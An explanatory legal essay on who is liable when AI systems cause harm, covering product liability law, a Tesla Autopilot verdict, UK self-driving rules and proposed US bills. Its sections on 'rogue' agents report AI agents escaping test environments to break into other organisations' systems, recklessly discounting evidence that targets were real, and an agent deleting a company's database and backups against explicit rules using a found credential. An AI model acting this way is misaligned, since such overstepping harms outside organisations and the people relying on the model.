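European courts may face the same question about words. The preamble to the EU directive excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the text was information, and an injured user would argue that the software that generated it was defective. The user has the better argument, because the directive covers damage that software causes by running, and a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, generates new advice for each reader. But no court has applied the new directive yet.

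### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products nationwide. People could sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about what a system does, and the federal government and the states could sue as well. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Companies could not use contracts to take away users' rights.

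The bill defines harm more broadly than the EU does, including financial loss, so someone like the shop manager might at least have a claim. She would still have to show that the scoring software was defective. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, although senators can introduce it again.

Critics usually object that product liability for software and AI would discourage innovation, particularly by small developers that cannot afford insurance or long lawsuits. The EU partly addresses this by letting a small software firm and a manufacturer that uses its component agree that the manufacturer will not pass the cost of a claim back to the firm. The manufacturer still has to compensate the victim in full.

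A more specific objection is that the test for design defects can be hard to apply to general-purpose models. In many states, a plaintiff has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. This test works well for a ladder, but people use a general-purpose model for everything from poetry to tax returns, and a change that makes it safer in one use may make it worse in another. Courts could deal with this by examining particular features, as Judge Conway did with age checks. An AI agent's permission to delete files without asking is also easier to assess than the whole model.

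Calling AI a product would not remove any constitutional protection for its output, because Congress cannot change the First Amendment by statute. Judges would still have to separate design from expression. The bill would also let states keep stricter laws, so companies would face a national minimum rather than a uniform rule. Supporters regard this as an advantage, unlike businesses that want uniform law.

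### Who is responsible for a car that drives itself

The shift of responsibility from user to manufacturer is easier to see with cars than with chatbots, because people already agree on what a driver must do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot only assisted drivers, who had to keep supervising it. McGee bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

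In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who was pressing the accelerator and admitted that he was not watching the road. The plaintiffs did not deny that he was careless, but argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Autopilot's name and Tesla's publicity encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It assessed the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in early 2026, and Tesla appealed.

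In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), they argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, and that Florida law limits such damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $129 million if based on Tesla's 33% share, and about $387 million if based on the plaintiffs' whole loss, in which case the jury's $200 million punitive award would stand. Florida state senator Tom Leek had proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March.

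Most drivers who crash while using such features cannot expect the manufacturer to share the blame. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had "overrode" Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. That finding makes the driver the obvious person to blame, though it does not determine liability. The jury in McGee's case had similar evidence about the accelerator and still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

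The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance when responsibility for driving passes from a person to a company. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. While the authorised feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

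The car may ask the user to take over, and the user's immunity ends if they fail to do so within the time allowed. The user would then be in a similar position to the pilots of Flight 447. The Act reduces the danger by requiring the car to give adequate warning, but its effect will depend largely on how much time regulators consider adequate. Some authorised vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee their journeys.

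The Act concerns driving offences and regulation. A 2018 British statute covers compensation. It makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove anything about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

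The Act also regulates labels directly, by creating offences for marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to do so. The jurors in Miami had to judge after a death whether the name "Autopilot" had misled drivers, whereas British regulators can act before anybody relies on such a name.

### Unpredictability as a defect

A product claim treats an AI system as a thing. Describing the system as a tool helps the company in such a claim only when the user decided what to do with it. If the software chose the harmful act itself, the company has less scope to blame the user. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants shifted blame from the user to the AI when the AI chose the illegal means. In a product claim, that share of the blame falls on the manufacturer, because it is liable for what its product does.

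According to the preamble to the EU directive, a company that builds a product that can start behaving in unforeseen ways stays liable for any harm this causes. The heating company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the system to treat a sick man's house as empty. The public is entitled to expect a heating system not to make that mistake, however the software arrived at it, and the company could have set a minimum temperature that the software could not override.

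Unpredictability is not always a defect. People buy AI agents partly to find solutions that nobody specified, and some unexpected results, such as an unusual holiday itinerary, are harmless. Users also know that chatbots make mistakes, so a company could argue that the public is not entitled to expect perfect answers. That argument weakens when the software can act, because users can check an answer before relying on it but may have no chance to check an action, such as deleting a file, before it happens.

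In Europe, manufacturers' best remaining defence may be that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anybody to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, even if the company lacked it. The defence would fail for the heating company, because a simulation with a bedridden occupant would have revealed the problem. The developer of a language model that harms somebody in a bizarre and unprecedented way has a better case, unless the court defines the defect as the model's general tendency to do unexpected things. That tendency was discoverable from the start, since everyone in the industry knows about it.

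## The defence that the AI acted on its own

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for developers. No human had directly instructed them to. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and traced the attack itself to about 700 AI agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Little more than a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether either company could be liable under American hacking law.

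In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". 葉 (2026) reports from Taiwan in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that at a US Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley listed attacks on the Department of Commerce, the Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission and several companies and universities.

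Anthropic examined its own incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A victim's lawyer would cite the configuration error as a human mistake, while a company that wanted to distance itself from the harm would emphasise the models' recklessness.

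Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer while doing the job the airline had given it, whereas these AI agents did something to organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test, and their developers had not asked for it.

### An act that nobody intended

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly got into another organisation's systems in this way would commit a crime. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found no clear answer on liability when an AI agent does the same.

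The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Most of its offences require that somebody "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. For some of them, the resulting damage can be reckless or even accidental, but the access must be intentional. This also limits private lawsuits, because victims can sue under the act only over conduct that violates it.

It is hard to find that intention in the summer incidents. Software has no legal intent, because it is not a legal person. The engineers intended to run a test in a closed environment. A company's intent generally comes from its employees, so if none of them meant the software to enter Hugging Face's systems, neither did the company.

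The gap does not protect everyone who uses an AI agent. If a user tells the AI to hack a bank, as Henry Brown did in one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, a court would treat the hack as his own intentional access, as it would if he had used a simpler program. The case is harder when he asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In that version, participants blamed the AI more than Brown, but a prosecutor needs a human defendant.

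Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained the problem at the hearing on 30 September. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Ohm does not regard AI agents as independent of their creators, but thinks civil and criminal hacking laws are badly suited to imposing liability for what the agents do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he described intent as a standard written for human perpetrators. He still saw a basis for civil cases in state tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, and in the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

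Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more pessimistic. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his warning that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that under current law "no one could be liable" for it.

Weil seems right about the hacking statute, although a company that discovered an intrusion and let it continue would then intend it. A victim could also sue for negligence, since connecting a hacking test to the internet by mistake looks like ordinary carelessness. But American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases between strangers. The cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding systems may count as such a loss, so a victim could prove carelessness and still recover little.

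Courts have only begun to deal with the question. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), that appeals court held in August that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law but its user might. A company testing its own AI agents is the user, so the question under this ruling becomes what the company intended. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that by mid-October prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the OpenAI incidents, although California's attorney general was making inquiries.

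There is a good reason not to drop the intent requirement altogether. Without it, an employee who opens the wrong shared folder or a programmer who mistypes an address and lands on someone else's server could be guilty of a crime.

### Judging conduct instead of intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed a way around the problem before the incidents happened, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They observe that several areas of law, including copyright, free speech and criminal law, make liability depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. If the law applies those tests to software, the people who use it may escape liability merely because software has no state of mind.

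Ayres and Balkin would judge AI by objective standards. A court can presume that an actor intends the ordinary consequences of its conduct, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design and use the software would be responsible for the result. Ayres and Balkin compare them to principals who have hired a legal agent, but their argument does not depend on software being a legal agent. Its main principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program.

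The standard would require the models in Anthropic's tests to act as carefully as a human security tester whom the company had hired to attack a simulated target. A careful tester who saw signs that the target was real would have stopped to ask. The models did not, so their conduct fell short and the company would be liable. Liability would not depend on whether a model "believed" that it was in a simulation, or on whether models believe anything.

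Vicarious liability already produces this result when the tester is an employee but, at least in English law, not when the tester is a machine. A company that automates the job may therefore currently improve its legal position. Ayres and Balkin's principle would remove that advantage.

The principle works better for compensation than for punishment. Making a company pay because its software acted carelessly resembles the liability employers already accept for their staff. Imprisoning an engineer for an intention that a court has only presumed would be much harder to justify. A human standard may also fit software badly, because an AI system can fail where no person would and notice things no person could. A court would have to decide whether to hold it to the standard of a careful person or a careful AI system.

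### California bars the defence

California took a narrower approach in AB 316, a law that came into force on 1 January 2026. In a civil case over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the law could well apply if a victim of the summer incidents sues them.

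AB 316 applies to everyone from the model's developer to the business that uses the product, and courts can apply it without deciding whether AI is a tool. It rules out only the defence that the AI acted on its own. The person suing must still prove their case, which in a negligence claim includes showing that the company was careless. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

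The exception for foreseeability matters most. "The AI did it by itself" is no longer a defence, but "we could not have foreseen that the AI would do this" still is, and a jury may hardly notice the difference. The second defence at least concerns the company's own knowledge, which witnesses and records can contradict. It also gets weaker with each incident. After July 2026, a developer that runs hacking tests can hardly call it unforeseeable that an AI agent might escape from one.

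When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that an AI system cannot bear fault, some jurors gave part of its share to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it. The exception for other people's fault in AB 316 leaves room for the same problem. The law prevents the AI from being blamed, but it does not require the company to take over the AI's share. A company could still blame a careless customer, a supplier, or weak security at the organisation whose systems its software entered.

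### "Anthropomorphizing" and the Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks that existing law can deal with AI agents and that talk of their independence is unhelpful. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said that companies had claimed their systems had gone out of control, but audit trails later showed that the systems had done as they were told.

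Ferguson uses tool framing against the companies, as California's Senator McNerney did for workplace software. Two years earlier, he had used similar reasoning in a company's favour. In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that selling a product with lawful and unlawful uses is wrong only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. He became chairman in 2025, and that December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr.

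The two positions are compatible because both hold a company responsible for what it directs and knows about, but not for everything that strangers might do with its product. Rytr's customers would have chosen to publish the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests. The dissent would still help a developer whose customer misused an AI agent, unless the developer had reason to expect the misuse.

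Ferguson's comparison works less well when the software does not follow its instructions. In April 2026 an AI agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody at PocketOS had told the agent to do this, and Brinsa explains that it broke the company's explicit safety rules. A credential it had found in an unrelated file allowed the deletion, and the cloud provider's system did not ask anyone to confirm. Brinsa argues that the software's power to delete the data came from people, who had left the credential within its reach. This is a sounder basis for responsibility than obedience, since it also covers an AI agent that ignores its instructions.

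Ferguson seems to accept something close to this for tests. He suggested that developers who instruct AI agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks should be liable for the harm, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. A developer would then be responsible for starting a dangerous test, whether or not the software followed its instructions.

To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It does not need to prove intent. Capelouto and Gold (2026) explain in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the commission had opened its investigation earlier in 2026, before the press reported it on 30 September. An official told reporters that Ferguson had been concerned about the companies even before the attack on Hugging Face. Curi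 (2026) reported on 15 October in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the commission had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. A subpoena demands information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Even a successful case might do little for Hugging Face. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the commission to recover victims' money. The usual result is an order to change the practice, with fines if the company disobeys. The FTC would also have to explain how a break-in at a software company injured consumers, as the law requires.

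Ferguson's speech was not a legal ruling, but other officials in the Trump administration share his preference for existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants liability to take the place of new rules. On 9 October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. If the hacking statute does not apply and negligence law compensates only some losses, the administration may be relying on a weak threat.

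### Two bills, two standards

Members of Congress have proposed different ways to strengthen that threat. On 1 October, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that both operators and developers of AI agents could face criminal charges and civil suits for hacking. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

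| Proposal | Who could be liable | What makes them liable | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators | Knowing that their AI agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking | Criminal and civil |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers | Failing to put reasonable safeguards in place, when they knew or should have known that the AI agent could hack | Criminal and civil |
| Trahan's draft | Developers | Harm by the AI agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Civil |

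Before the text came out, Hawley said that his bill would make companies liable for reckless design. The test for developers in 葉's account is lower than recklessness. "Should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, and legislators seldom make ordinary carelessness a crime when nobody has been killed or hurt. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. A defence lawyer would ask whether an engineer who misconfigured a test network deserves the same charge as a hacker.

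The Hawley–Murphy bill would close much of the intent gap for incidents like those of summer 2026. A company that tests its models' hacking skills knows they have some ability to hack, so a trial would focus on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill could not apply to the 2026 incidents, because the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

Trahan's draft spares victims that argument about safeguards, but it does not help them against a careless operator who is not also the developer. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act would allow product liability claims against developers and, in some cases, deployers.

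None of these proposals is law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced their bill, while Hawley's press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as announced. Trahan had only published a draft. Like the AI LEAD Act, both proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Hawley also disagrees on this with much of his party, whose members on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China.

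### One test programme under both rules

Negligence and strict liability can lead a company to take the same precautions but make different people pay for accidents. In *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, Thomas Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute interviewed the tort scholars Catherine Sharkey and Abraham, starting from the usual aim of safety policy, which is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

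Suppose a developer runs hacking tests all year. If an AI agent gets out of a test and enters another company's systems, it causes $10 million in damage, a figure invented for this example. The developer can run the tests without safeguards, buy an isolated test network, or buy an isolated network and have people watch it around the clock.

| Safeguards | Cost per year | Chance of an intrusion per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
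|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Isolated network | $200,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Isolated network and constant monitoring | $500,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $600,000 |

The isolated network has the lowest total cost. Under a common test for negligence, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The network costs $200,000 and prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so a developer without it is negligent. Adding monitoring would cost another $300,000 and prevent only $100,000 more in expected harm, so the test does not require it.

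Under negligence, the developer therefore buys the isolated network but not monitoring. In the one year in fifty when an AI agent still gets out, the developer has met its duty, so the other company bears the whole $10 million loss. Under strict liability, the developer makes the same choice, because monitoring would still cost more than it saved, but it pays the $10 million. Its expected cost rises from $200,000 to $400,000 a year, and the victim's falls to zero.

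In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The remaining 2% in the example is such a risk, and the question is who should bear it. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's tests, which is a strong argument that the developer should.

Strict liability can also change what the developer does. Suppose the tests are worth $300,000 a year to the developer and their full cost to everyone is $400,000. Under negligence the developer pays only $200,000, for the network, so it runs the tests. Under strict liability it would face the full cost, and it would stop the tests or find a cheaper way to make them safe. It would also have a reason to look for precautions that no judge would think to ask about, which matters when the developer understands its software far better than any court.

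Weil made a fuller case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the training and deployment of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category in which American courts put blasting. Anyone who blasts rock pays for the damage, however carefully they worked. Courts might not extend the category to hacking, since it traditionally concerns physical harm and an AI agent that copies a company's files causes none. That is one reason to want a statute like Trahan's instead of waiting for judges to extend the category.

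### Innovation, insurance and who can prevent the harm

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful work. This can happen when other people receive part of the benefit. If the tests also produce warnings about dangerous models that are worth $200,000 a year to others, their full value is $500,000 a year, which exceeds their total cost of $400,000. A strictly liable developer would still stop them, because it pays for all the harm but receives only $300,000 of the benefit. The government could subsidise such tests, which seems fairer than making the occasional victim pay for them.

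The objection about competition with China is weaker than it sounds in Congress. Competition is a reason for the United States to support its AI companies, but it does not justify making the owner of a hacked website bear the loss.

Strict liability works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. If an AI system has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss is $50 million a year. A developer worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so it counts the risk as $5 million a year. It would refuse to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger completely, even though the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $50 million a year.

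Weil's answer is to require liability insurance and let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. Insurers would then charge developers with poor safeguards more. But insurers set prices using records of past losses, and few exist for AI. A flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that AI agents bring significant and unpredictable legal risks. Insurers may respond with low coverage limits or prices that small developers, unlike the largest ones, could not afford.

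*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares liability with two alternatives. Companies could receive immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and openness about their systems, or a no-fault scheme could compensate victims quickly without anyone having to prove fault. Immunity might bring problems to light sooner, since companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to say little, but it leaves victims of audited companies with nothing. A no-fault scheme pays victims, but it encourages caution only if riskier companies contribute more, which requires someone to measure the risk, as an insurer would. The two would probably work better together than separately.

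Regulation can also address harms that no payment could compensate for. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum penalty as $20 million per violation.

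People still disagree about which company should pay when several had some control. Economists of law generally think it should be whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the summer incidents, that was the developer, which built the models, ran the tests and chose the safeguards. The victims could have had better security, but they did not know that anyone was running a test.

The answer is less clear in the PocketOS case. Anthropic, which developed the model, could have trained it to ask before deleting anything. Cursor, which built the AI agent on that model, could have made the agent ask. PocketOS could have kept the credential out of its reach, and the cloud provider could have required a second confirmation, which was perhaps the cheapest fix. If Trahan's draft covers customers as well as outsiders, it would apparently make the developer liable for such losses, even though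 the developer cannot see which credentials its customers leave exposed. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a court would consider what each company knew and how careful it was, which would make the trial longer and more expensive. A strictly liable developer would presumably set contract terms for its customers, for instance by refusing to cover damage done with credentials that allow deletion without confirmation. Those terms would not bind an outsider who was harmed, but they would give customers a reason to check what their AI agents can access.
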